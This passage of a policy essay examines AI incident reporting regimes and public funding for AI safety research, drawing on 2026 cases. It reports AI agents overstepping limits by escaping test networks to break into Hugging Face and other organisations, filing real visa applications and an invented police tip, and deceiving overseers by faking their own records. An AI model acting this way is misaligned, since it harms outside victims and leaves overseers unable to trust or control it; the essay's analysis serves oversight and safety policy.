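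SB 53's provision on loss of control does not apply because nobody was hurt. The provision on deception fits better because the agents had faked parts of their own records, but METR published that finding 16 days after the hearing. The deception would also have had to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI describes the incident as a "warning shot" for the world, and if a law about catastrophic risk did not require the company to report it, that law seems badly calibrated.

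Others in California have drawn the same conclusion. OpenAI has called for a stronger SB 53, and the state's attorney general has announced an investigation of the break-in. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

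OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. But the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or oblige developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry. Other companies learned of the danger from the public announcement.

GovAI points out that the public heard about all the recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, the AI companies or the companies their agents had breached. None came to light through a mandatory report. This suggests that the mandatory systems contributed little, although they may have received some reports, since California keeps its reports confidential.

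### How long did other disclosures take?

The next table compares the Hugging Face case with others. Dashes mark dates missing from the sources for those rows, TechRadar and Mission Local.

| Case | Event | Company found it | Told those affected | Told the public | Delay after the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days to notice, 10 to the public |
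| OpenAI: Australia's Medicare portal | – | – | 84 days after the breach | Between July and October 2026 | 84 days to notice |
| Anthropic: first three break-ins | One in June 2026 | Late July | By September | 30 July | At least 30 days to the public for the June case |
| Anthropic: fourth break-in | January 2026 | August | By September | September | More than 7 months to the public |
| Anthropic: US visa forms | May 2026, and August of a disputed year | Probably in a review that began in July 2026 | 8 October | By 9 October | 130–160 days to notice for the May form |
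| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | By 9 October | 81 days to notice |
| Google: break-ins at three companies | May 2026 | – | – | About September | About four months to confirmation |
| Meta: access to outside systems | – | – | – | By September 2026 | – |

In the visa case, Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The practice copy wouldn't load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It did this 20 times. The department processed none of the applications. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, says they came in May and August but gives no year. If the 2025 date is right, the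 department didn't hear about most of them for more than 13 months.

The false tip came from another Claude model during a test on real websites. The model reached a page asking for information about an unsolved murder, invented a sighting of someone near the crime scene and submitted it. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example text for its task. A spam filter caught the tip before homicide detectives saw it. The police still criticised the delay, reasonably, because an invented sighting could send detectives after an innocent person.

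A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does little when a company isn't looking for incidents. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip and another nine to tell the police. If the law had required it to report within 72 hours of discovery, the deadline New York will apply to critical safety incidents, the police would have heard by 1 October. That is six days sooner, but 75 of the 81 days of delay would have remained.

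Delay can also destroy evidence. The security executive who criticised the federal guidance points out in TechRadar that organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days. An Australian agency that followed this practice would have had six days left to save its records of the Medicare breach when OpenAI got in touch.

### Did one disclosure lead other companies to look?

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* credits OpenAI's announcement with prompting Anthropic's July investigation. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. It published them nine days after OpenAI's announcement, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and urged other developers to carry out similar reviews.

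This first search missed a batch of transcripts. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for an upcoming outside investigation of the incidents by METR, and they recorded a fourth break-in, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, about 2% of the total. Claude reviewed those and found the same four break-ins and nothing else as bad or worse. This is only partly reassuring, because METR had found that AI agents doing similar work overlooked things a careful person would have caught. When Anthropic later looked for less serious cases, it found the visa forms, the false tip and several others.

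All four break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner, Irregular. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online. Checking the network traffic could have revealed this earlier. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office asked whether anyone at either company had noticed anything unusual before 23 July, and complained that Anthropic had not answered the same question in August.

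OpenAI also reviewed millions of past records and found that forbidden communication between agents, and attempts to probe their surroundings, had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack. But its disclosures were incomplete. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents had hijacked a German website, according to Mission Local.

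Google and Meta also disclosed break-ins after July. The timing suggests that they followed the others' example, but it doesn't show that either company searched its records because of Hugging Face.

Developers had reason to look for incidents sooner. METR's May *Frontier Risk Report* had documented dozens of them across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic began searching two months later, after a break-in with a named victim. Airlines had likewise learned from near misses only when the danger was obvious.

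### Did voluntary disclosure work?

The October disclosures are the best evidence that voluntary disclosure worked. Anthropic told the State Department and the Philadelphia police that an AI model had sent them the forms and the tip, although nobody at either appears to have known and the company could probably have kept quiet. OpenAI also published far more than any law required, including its staff's decision on 27 June to let the test continue.

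OpenAI had less choice about its first announcement. Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion publicly and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI could have delayed the announcement, but staying silent would have been a large risk.

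Companies were also under political pressure throughout. When Anthropic published its first three cases, the White House was days from a deadline for a voluntary framework on advanced AI, according to Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. Members of Congress soon demanded records. The Super Intelligence Force's October statement on reporting came the day after Anthropic contacted the State Department, so it can't explain Anthropic's decision.

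Once companies were looking for serious incidents, they mostly disclosed what they found, and pressure probably helped. But voluntary disclosure failed in May and June, when OpenAI had its first warnings and there was no publicly known victim. If OpenAI had told other developers in late May that its agents were getting onto the internet, Anthropic might have begun its search eight weeks earlier. An earlier search might have prevented one of Anthropic's own break-ins, which happened in June.

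OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Frontier Model Forum's agreement to share information about dangerous capabilities. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI sent a warning through the Forum. Anthropic said the public announcement prompted its search, which suggests that any private warning had little effect.

All these judgements are based on cases that somebody disclosed. TechRadar's author counts more than 80 incidents, far more than the companies have disclosed, but his count would still leave out a break-in that a company found and hid.

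### Near misses that nobody had to report

Several events came close to causing serious harm outside the company, or gave warning of it, but no law appears to have required a report:

- On 8 May, an OpenAI agent with an impossible task tried to get around its internet block and failed.
- On 26 May, OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and used other people's Hugging Face accounts, more than six weeks before the break-in.
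- On 27 June, OpenAI's staff investigated the suspicious network activity and let the test continue.
- On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken over a server inside OpenAI.
- In July, a software maintainer refused the malicious code that an agent offered him during the British government's test.
- On 18 July, the Philadelphia police's spam filter stopped the invented tip.
- In the visa case, the State Department received 20 false applications and processed none.

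Some of these had already broken through a control, so strictly they were incidents, but nobody outside is known to have been seriously harmed. The server takeover is the least certain entry because the EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, and the company would have had to judge whether this was one.

The voluntary federal guidance of October 2026 covers most of these events, but an employee who saw no reason to stop the test on 27 June would probably not have thought it worth reporting to the government.

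## How should a reporting system for AI be designed?

Most recent proposals would require companies to report serious incidents to the government and let other people report what they see through a voluntary channel. The proposals disagree about near misses, about whether a report should protect the company that files it, and about who should investigate. These choices affect one another. For example, a company that fears a lawsuit will report fewer near misses, even if the reporting form is well designed.

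*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) divides the design into seven choices and examines how nine American industries made them: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. The right-hand column shows what aviation's ASRS does.

| Choice | Options | ASRS |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or holding someone accountable | Learning |
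| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims or others; a regulator or another body | Pilots, controllers and other aviation staff report to NASA, which does not regulate them |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far things have gone | Hazards, near misses or actual harm | Hazards and near misses |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary |
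| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, an audit or action by a regulator | NASA sends alerts and publishes some reports without names |

A reporting system's policy goal limits its other design choices. If the goal is to learn from failures, people need to describe their own mistakes, and they will say less if whoever reads their reports can fine them. But a system meant to hold people accountable needs to know who they are. Wei and Heim found that few systems have both goals, and they suggest running a separate system for each. For example, an AI company might report a break-in to an authority that can punish the company, while its engineers report near misses to a body with no power to punish.

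### Should reporting be compulsory?

Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary national hub for AI incidents, probably run by NIST. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) argued that voluntary reports would keep policymakers up to date without holding back useful AI. A voluntary system can also collect reports of problems that lawmakers did not anticipate.

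Getting companies to join is difficult. The American railway regulator copied ASRS and had NASA run the new system too, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it didn't work. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be keener to join, since developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical details.

Some evidence suggests that compulsory reporting reduces harm. Kesari (2023), which Wei and Heim cite, found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Careful drafting also mattered, because some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

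*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, CSET, 2024) recommends three channels: mandatory reporting of certain incidents, voluntary reporting of incidents the law doesn't cover, and a simple channel for the public, journalists and watchdogs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also combines mandatory reporting by developers with voluntary reporting by users, an approach California followed in SB 53. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) focuses on mandatory reporting of threats to national security.

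Combining compulsory and voluntary reporting makes sense because a legal duty reaches companies that would rather say nothing, and voluntary channels reach people the law doesn't cover. The California report suggests exempting developers from some compulsory reporting if they test their models thoroughly before release and publish a summary. But testing is a poor reason to excuse a company from reporting, because the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test of this kind.

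### Who should report?

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that reporting start with frontier developers, who know the most about their own systems. Several of these researchers worked at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would be reporting.

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that laws based on computing power miss much of the danger from agents. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The developer of an open model, which anyone can download, often can't see what people do with it. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from the whole supply chain, including the businesses that build products on a model. They would base coverage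 on how independently a system acts, which tools it has and where people use it.

Reports from several sources fill gaps. One study estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of bird collisions with commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7%.

Users rarely report problems to the government. In a European Commission poll of consumers who had problems with a product, 81% told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a public authority. An AI company therefore needs its own channel for complaints and a duty to report the serious ones to the government.

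Wei and Heim raise a more basic doubt about copying aviation. Pilots share a working environment, so one pilot's report makes sense to another. But a chatbot that gives bad medical advice has little in common with an agent that deletes a company's files. Unions also help run some of aviation's reporting programmes, and AI companies have almost no unions.

This is a good argument against using one form for every AI accident, but aviation doesn't use a single form either. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, such as mechanics and flight attendants. Frontier developers also have more in common than their customers do. They all run agents in closed test networks, monitor them with software and keep logs. A learning system could begin with these developers, while hospitals and employers report through their own channels.

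| Proposal | Who reports | What they report | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and Frase | Organisations named in the law must; anyone may | Events in which an AI system caused harm | An independent agency investigates significant incidents |
| Kolt and colleagues | Frontier developers, by choice or by law | Harm, near misses, dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Government receives everything; participating developers and outside experts receive the parts about risks and safeguards |
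| *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* | Developers must; users may | A narrow list of harms at first, which officials can widen | Officials pass reports to the relevant agencies and may share anonymised findings with industry |
| GovAI | Frontier developers must | Incidents and near misses, including those in training, testing and internal use | Independent investigators examine the most serious; developers plan repairs and officials check them |
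| Matias and Zhang | Companies along the whole supply chain | Incidents chosen by a system's autonomy, tools and use | Analysts follow common standards and disclose conflicts of interest |

### Who should receive the reports?

The main argument for sending reports to a neutral body such as NASA is that people will be more candid with it than with a regulator. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may not want to hear about failures, because a long list of them makes the regulator look bad too. But a neutral body can only warn people and can't make a company change anything, as a regulator can.

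Serious incidents could go to a regulator and near misses to a neutral body, which would share its findings without names. According to Kolt and colleagues, any government body that receives reports needs technical skill, independence, the ability to keep secrets, and the resources and authority to respond. CAISI has the technical skill, but its commercial remit makes its independence more doubtful.

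Companies also need to know where to send a report. In cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies impose a total of at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. The US Coast Guard avoids this problem by running a single centre that takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then forwards each to the right agency. An AI centre could do the same. If hiring software unlawfully rejected an applicant, the centre could send the report to the officials who enforce employment law. The California report points out that such officials can often act under existing laws.

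### Should near misses count?

GovAI wants the law to require developers to report near misses. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, also think the state laws require too much harm before a company has to report. They would require companies to report stolen models and loss of control even if nobody was hurt, and to report unexpected abilities in fields such as biology and hacking. They add that the law should not make developers decide whether an event shows a greater risk of catastrophe before reporting it, because officials need the report to help them judge that.

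The Frontier Model Forum prefers voluntary channels for near misses. It argues that a broad duty to report would make the important reports hard to find among the rest, and that companies would interpret vague terms differently, so nobody could compare their figures. The California report also favors starting with a short list of harms and widening it after officials have seen the reports that come in.

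Vague reporting rules cause trouble. American carmakers were unsure which documents about defects they had to hand over, and some took advantage of the confusion. One denied that a fault affected safety and later recalled its cars because of it. However, in one hospital study, 82% of reported incidents had caused no harm and fewer than 1% had caused major harm, so a system that took only the worst cases would have missed nearly all of the reports.

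A law could avoid much of the vagueness by defining near misses through facts that engineers can see in a log. For example, a developer might have to report whenever an agent:

- connects to a network it has no permission to use;
- switches off or alters its monitoring;
- gets past every safeguard except the last.

Under the first rule, OpenAI would have had to report its agents' internet access in May 2026 once staff noticed it, whatever they thought it meant. Such a list would still omit new kinds of near miss, so the voluntary channel would remain useful.

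### What if officials receive too many reports?

Suppose one company's agents attempt 10 million tasks a day, and its monitoring flags one attempt in 100,000 as a possible incident or near miss. If the company reports them all, officials receive 100 reports a day, or about 3,000 a month. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) receives more than three times as many. But if an analyst needs half an hour for each report, reviewing 100 reports takes 50 hours, which would occupy more than six people working eight-hour days.

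Officials can cut this work by sorting the reports by severity, then grouping the minor ones by apparent cause, such as the same model misusing the same tool. Suppose the 90 minor reports fall into ten groups:

| Severity | Example | Reports a day | Reports an analyst reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | An agent breaks into another organisation's computers | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | An agent gets past one safeguard and another stops it | 9 | 9 |
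| Minor | The first safeguard stops the agent | 90 | 15: one from each group, plus 5 chosen at random |
| Total | | 100 | 25 |

Reading 25 reports takes 12.5 hours, which leaves two analysts a few hours to follow up the severe case. Grouping also reveals patterns. If 40 of the minor reports involve one newly updated tool, the analysts can see at once that the update needs attention, even though each report looks trivial on its own.

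Analysts check some minor reports at random because the software will sometimes file a severe event as minor. Suppose it does this once a day and the misfiled report is never one of the ten examples. If the analysts pick five of the other 80 minor reports, they have a 1 in 16 chance of finding it each day and an 86% chance of finding at least one within 30 days. The checks would expose a recurring fault in the sorting but would probably miss a single misfiled emergency. The sorting software may also be an AI model, and METR could not rule out that the model it used in the Hugging Face inquiry had misled it.

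This estimate depends heavily on the assumed rate of one in 100,000. Anthropic's first scan of its old transcripts flagged about 2% for closer review. At that rate, the company in this example would flag 200,000 runs a day, so it would have to do most of the filtering itself before reporting anything. Officials would then need to check how it filtered them.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, counts this kind of sorting among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Very few incidents would need to go to other governments, and Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose eight criteria for identifying them.

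A reporting system can't work without staff. The California report includes an estimate that running the compulsory cyber-reporting system under CIRCIA for ten years would cost billions of dollars, though the report predicts much larger benefits. A system for a handful of frontier developers should cost far less than CIRCIA's, which covers 316,000 organisations.

### Do careful companies look worse?

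Better monitoring can make a company look worse, as with carmakers' crash reports. Arnold and Llerena warn that under voluntary reporting, more open companies also attract more scrutiny. A legal duty to report could make matters worse if it applied only to problems found in a risk assessment, because a company could avoid reporting by skipping the assessment or doing it badly.

They suggest requiring every company to meet a minimum standard of assessment and letting companies combine and anonymise some of their reports. They also favour reports at regular intervals, so that companies would not be tempted to rush an assessment just before a product launch.

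Officials could also measure how well each company detects near misses. Suppose 100 near misses occur at each of two companies, and the careful company finds and reports 90 while the careless one finds and reports 10. An auditor hides 20 artificial near misses in each company's logs. The careful company finds 18 of them and the careless one finds two, so their detection rates are about 90% and 10%. Dividing each company's number of reports by its detection rate gives an estimate of 100 real near misses at both.

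The estimate for the careless company would be rough because it rests on only two finds. Artificial near misses may also be easier to spot than real ones. Officials would still learn which company had the weaker monitoring, and would no longer treat a low count as proof of safety.

### Should a report protect the company that files it?

Companies fear that a report will become evidence against them, so Kolt and colleagues suggest a safe harbour that protects them from liability arising from taking part in the reporting system, modelled on those in environmental and financial regulation. GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports, though people may not act as they say they would.

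A wide safe harbour could protect negligent companies. Manufacturers have used confidential settlements and court orders to keep product defects secret. The FAA spares a pilot who misreads an altitude and admits it, but an AI company may have decided over several months to spend less on safeguards. Reporting the result should not excuse such a deliberate decision.

A narrower version would protect the report but not the facts in it. In the earlier example, an agent damaged a customer's database after a manager ignored two alerts. If the developer admitted this in its report, the customer could not quote the report in court but could still sue, demand the developer's logs and emails, and question the manager. The law could withdraw the protection if the developer lied, committed a crime or failed to fix a fault it had already reported. Kolt and colleagues also want penalties for careless or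 deliberate misreporting.

Under this protection, though, a customer who never learns about the alerts may not know what to ask for. A duty to tell victims the basic facts would reduce that problem. Companies worried about lawsuits may also write less down, which leaves investigators with less to find whether or not the report is protected. The case for a safe harbour is therefore stronger for near misses, where there is no victim to compensate, and a trial could start with those.

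The California report uses "safe harbour" in a different sense, to mean protection for outside researchers who test AI models. Developers' terms of service often forbid such testing. More than 350 researchers and campaigners called for this protection in March 2024.

### What should stay confidential?

A detailed account of how an AI agent escaped could help someone cause another escape. This danger may last longer than it does with ordinary software, because a model's bad behaviour is probabilistic and harder to remove than a software flaw, which a company can usually patch.

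But secrecy also harms defenders. The California report notes that a jailbreak for one model often works on others, so the developers of those models need to hear about it. It recommends releasing general information about the risk, but warning everyone who can fix the problem before publishing the details. Arnold and Llerena stress the value of publicity, since outsiders took only days to ask many of the most useful questions about the Hugging Face break-in.

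Kolt and colleagues propose that the information in a report should depend on who receives it. An incident report to competitors would describe the dangerous behaviour but leave out the model's design and training data, which only the government would see. They would also withhold the reporting company's name from competitors, though they admit that readers could sometimes guess it from the tests described.

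Under their plan, only developers that contribute reports would receive them. This addresses the problem in economic models of sharing, where a company does best by taking information and giving none. They also suggest that companies pay a deposit on joining and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. However, if a non-member's agents have a dangerous fault, withholding the warning from that company puts other people at risk. Urgent warnings should therefore go to every developer, and only members should receive the detailed analysis.

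### What should a report contain?

CSET (2025), in a follow-up to Dixon and Frase's paper, organises the contents of a report under technical data, the circumstances and people involved, and what happened afterwards. The state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, according to Arnold and Llerena. They list questions that would have helped outsiders judge the Hugging Face break-in, some of them from the researcher Stephen Casper. These include:

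- How hard was it to get out of the test network?
- What instructions and incentives did the agents have?
- How did their safeguards differ from those on the company's public products?
- How long did the company take to notice the break-in, stop it and warn those affected?
- Had anything similar happened before?
- What will the company change before it restarts the test?

Nobody could answer all of these questions within 72 hours. The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have found the cause by then. Wei and Heim suggest that a company send a brief first notice of a severe incident, then correct and complete it later. Officials can use the first notice to decide whether they need to step in, and other engineers can learn from the completed report.

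### Who should investigate?

The Frontier Model Forum expects the developer's technical, legal and security teams to lead the response to an incident, with outside experts or government agencies helping in serious cases. This is sensible while an agent is still outside the developer's control, because the developer knows its own systems and can start work within minutes. It works less well for finding out afterwards whether managers ignored a warning, as the limits that OpenAI set on METR's inquiry showed.

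Dixon and Frase propose an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents, and GovAI would also require independent investigations of sufficiently serious near misses. The agency could be modeled on the NTSB, which has no power to punish. Companies cooperate with the NTSB partly because taking part in an investigation gives them access to what it learns. The AI agency would also need a legal right to demand logs, question staff and run the model involved. Congress would have to create it by law to keep it from being disbanded as the Cyber Safety Review Board was.

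Finding investigators might be hard because many people with the right skills work for the developers or used to. Matias and Zhang want strict rules on documenting and limiting conflicts of interest. They also warn that the training of some models rewards them for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to prevent this.

Investigators also need records made before anyone knew they would matter. GovAI wants the law to specify what data developers must keep and to make it easier to tell whose agent did something. Hugging Face could not work that out by itself. The usual 90 days of storage would be too short, because Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its own break-ins.

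Under GovAI's last recommendation, developers would have to follow the investigation with a plan to fix the failure. Officials would check that they had carried it out, and the lessons would go to the rest of the industry. After METR's inquiry, for instance, an official could have set a deadline for every other developer to check its own tests for impossible tasks and report what it had done about them.

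## Should governments pay for AI safety research?

An investigation can show why a safeguard failed, but designing a better one takes further research. The economic argument for public funding is that a company pays for all of its safety research but shares the benefits with competitors and the public, so companies do too little. This argument is convincing for only some safety research, because developers also have commercial reasons to make their products reliable.

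### Which research would companies neglect?

Suppose an AI developer could spend $10 million developing a way to stop AI agents from forging their own logs, which would prevent $30 million of harm. The developer would avoid $6 million in losses, competitors that copied the method would avoid $9 million, and people who had never bought anything from these companies would avoid $15 million. The developer would lose $4 million by doing the research, so it doesn't, even though everyone together would be $20 million better off.

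More generally, a company that receives a fraction *s* of a benefit *B* will pay a cost *c* only if *sB* is greater than *c*. Here *s* is one fifth, so the company would pay for the method only if it prevented more than $50 million of harm. A patent could raise *s* by letting the company charge its competitors, but any competitor that refused to pay would go without the safeguard.

Companies capture a much larger share of the benefit from some kinds of safety research than from others. Customers leave a company whose AI agents delete their files, so the company gains a lot by preventing such deletions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly, began partly as safety research. Companies adopted it without a subsidy because it made chatbots more useful.

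People who fund and study AI research disagree about what companies neglect. *AI Forge* (2026), from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, points to problems in military and intelligence work, where systems may act faster than people can supervise them. DARPA says companies neglect these problems because solving them has no immediate commercial payoff. One such problem is working out why an agent failed after a long series of actions, without being able to look inside the model.

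Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that leading developers are best placed to do the research that needs their newest models and a lot of computing power. OpenAI thinks outsiders are better suited to theoretical and exploratory work, especially on ideas that would matter if today's methods stopped working on more capable systems.

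*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares safety papers from companies and universities. It finds that companies concentrate on work done before release, such as alignment and testing, and do less research on harm that occurs once people are using a system, for example in health care or finance. Outsiders can't easily study this harm because the companies hold the records of how people use their models. The paper suggests outside researchers would probably need legal protection as well as access.

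DARPA and OpenAI both have an interest in where they draw the line between public and private funding. The military could buy the research it needs like any other customer, and OpenAI's way of dividing the work leaves the most expensive experiments to companies like itself. The case for public money is strongest where the results would help everyone but earn little for the company that paid for the research. A company has even less reason to fund research that might show its own product is too dangerous to sell.

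### How much money is there?

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project, used software to search academic papers for work on AI safety. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, or 2% of all AI research. ETO found no accepted definition of AI safety, so it used a very broad one. The share has probably risen since then, because safety papers have become much more common at the main machine learning conferences.

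Publication counts are a poor measure of safety research at the companies that build the most capable models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the ten companies that published the most safety articles from 2019 to 2024 in ETO's count, though Bosch, which makes car parts and appliances, is. In Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024), the companies respond that they don't publish all their safety research and that safety is part of their ordinary work.

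The US government has already paid for some AI safety research. The National Science Foundation (NSF) opened a programme for safe machine learning in February 2023, with a final deadline of January 2024, according to NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). NSF announced 11 university projects. In one, researchers at Virginia Tech and Berkeley set out to keep power systems safe when conditions differ from those the software learned from, a danger much like the one in Arnold and Toner's OptiVolt story. Some of the programme's money was private, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

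DARPA and NSF began a larger effort, AI Forge, in 2026. CAISSI helps guide it, and universities will do the research. In August, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) created the Alignment Project in 2025. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists the project's backers, which include Canadian and Australian public bodies, charities, and companies such as Microsoft and Anthropic. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the first round. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a separate government agency, runs the Safeguarded AI programme, which seeks mathematical guarantees that a system will stay within set limits. ARIA's *Funded projects* introduces its research teams, whose specialities include formal verification, the use of proofs to check software.

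HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the AI Security Institute more money in October. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the philanthropic figures below, and Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* gives one company's spending for comparison.

| Who pays | Amount | Period | What it pays for |
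|---|---|---|---|
| NSF and private partners | $10.9 million | Grants from a programme that opened in 2023 | 11 university projects on safe machine learning |
| DARPA and NSF, through AI Forge | $750,000 to $3 million a project | Up to one year each | University research on understanding, controlling and protecting AI systems |
| The Alignment Project's public and private backers | Over £27 million | First round, launched in 2025 | More than 60 alignment projects |
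| ARIA, through Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Budget when it launched in 2024 | Mathematical safety guarantees |
| British government | £120 million extra | Not stated | The AI Security Institute's testing and research |
| Coefficient Giving | $168 million, $351 million and over $1 billion | 2024, 2025 and a forecast for 2026 | Technical safety, security, and bringing people into the field |
| Anthropic | Nearly $10 billion | July to September 2026 | All its computing power and infrastructure |

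One philanthropic funder therefore expects to commit more in a year than the British and NSF programmes in the table combined. Anthropic spent as much on computing every two and a half hours as NSF's 11 grants cost in total. But most of a developer's computing spending is unrelated to safety, and Anthropic's figure includes the cost of serving customers.

Anthropic has disclosed something closer to a safety budget. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how the company tracks its use of computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety took about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* gives a range of 6% to 12% for safety monitoring, but it may have combined the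 safety figure with the share for AI-driven research, which was about 12%.

We can't turn 6% into dollars without knowing how much of Anthropic's computing went to research. If half did, safety research would have used about $300 million of computing in the third quarter, more than 25 times the value of NSF's 11 grants. This estimate leaves out salaries and assumes that one week in July was typical and that Anthropic and NSF count the same work as safety research.

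Definitions can change the public totals just as much. Britain's October package also included £165 million to detect biological threats and develop treatments, partly with AI. Counting this as AI safety would more than double the £120 million in the table.

The public money is also unreliable. UK AISI says it is unlikely to run a programme like the Alignment Project in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. In the United States, overall federal science funding is set to fall in 2027, according to congressional testimony by the White House's senior science adviser (reported in Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

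### Does government research pay off?

*Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and colleagues, 2019) estimates that an extra $10 million from the National Institutes of Health, which funds American medical research, for a research area led to between two and three more patents by drug and biotechnology companies. Governments tend to fund fields that already look promising, so simply comparing well-funded fields with poorly funded ones would be misleading. Azoulay and colleagues instead used differences in funding that came from the agency's rules. Its committees score applications by scientific field, but institutes responsible for different diseases decide which ones to pay for, so equally good applications could succeed for one disease and fail for another.

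It also helps to follow one invention from the laboratory to its use, because a patent doesn't show that anybody is safer. Arnold and Toner mention the sensors in modern airbags. In the early 1980s, engineers at the University of California, Berkeley, learned to make tiny moving parts from thin layers of silicon, using methods from chip manufacturing. NSF helped set up a centre there in 1986 where companies could work with university researchers on such devices. Analog Devices, an American chip maker, used the technique in a sensor that detects the sudden deceleration of a crash, and carmakers began fitting it in the early 1990s.

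Public research helped to make a better and cheaper airbag sensor, but airbags already existed with bulkier mechanical sensors, so not every life they have saved is due to that research. Analog Devices also spent its own money on the product, and in 1991 Congress guaranteed demand by passing a law that would make airbags compulsory in new cars. Without similar pressure from customers or regulators, AI developers might ignore a good safeguard from a university if it slowed their agents down.

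The medical study would be hard to repeat with AI safety grants. Eleven NSF projects are too few, and a better way to monitor an agent may never be patented. The Alignment Project is more promising because it has more than 60 winners, and experts reviewed a large pool of proposals. If the AI Security Institute kept the experts' scores, researchers could compare the projects that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost. They would need a measure closer to safety than the number of papers, such as whether developers adopted a method and whether it stopped any failures.

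### Does safety research just make AI more capable?

Some research labelled as safety research mainly makes AI more powerful. Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues (2024) use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, they combined each language model's scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then checked how closely results on each safety test followed that score.

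Scores on many of the safety tests, including well-known tests of truthfulness and moral judgement, closely followed the models' general capability. A company could do better on these tests by training a bigger model, without any new work on safety. But on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were more dangerous.

When judging results, a funder could allow for the gains that greater capability would normally bring. Suppose a new method raises a model's score on an honesty test from 60 to 70 but also makes the model more capable, and other models that capable usually score 68. Only two of the ten points then look like additional progress on safety. The estimate is rough, because a correlation across models doesn't show what caused the improvement in any one of them.

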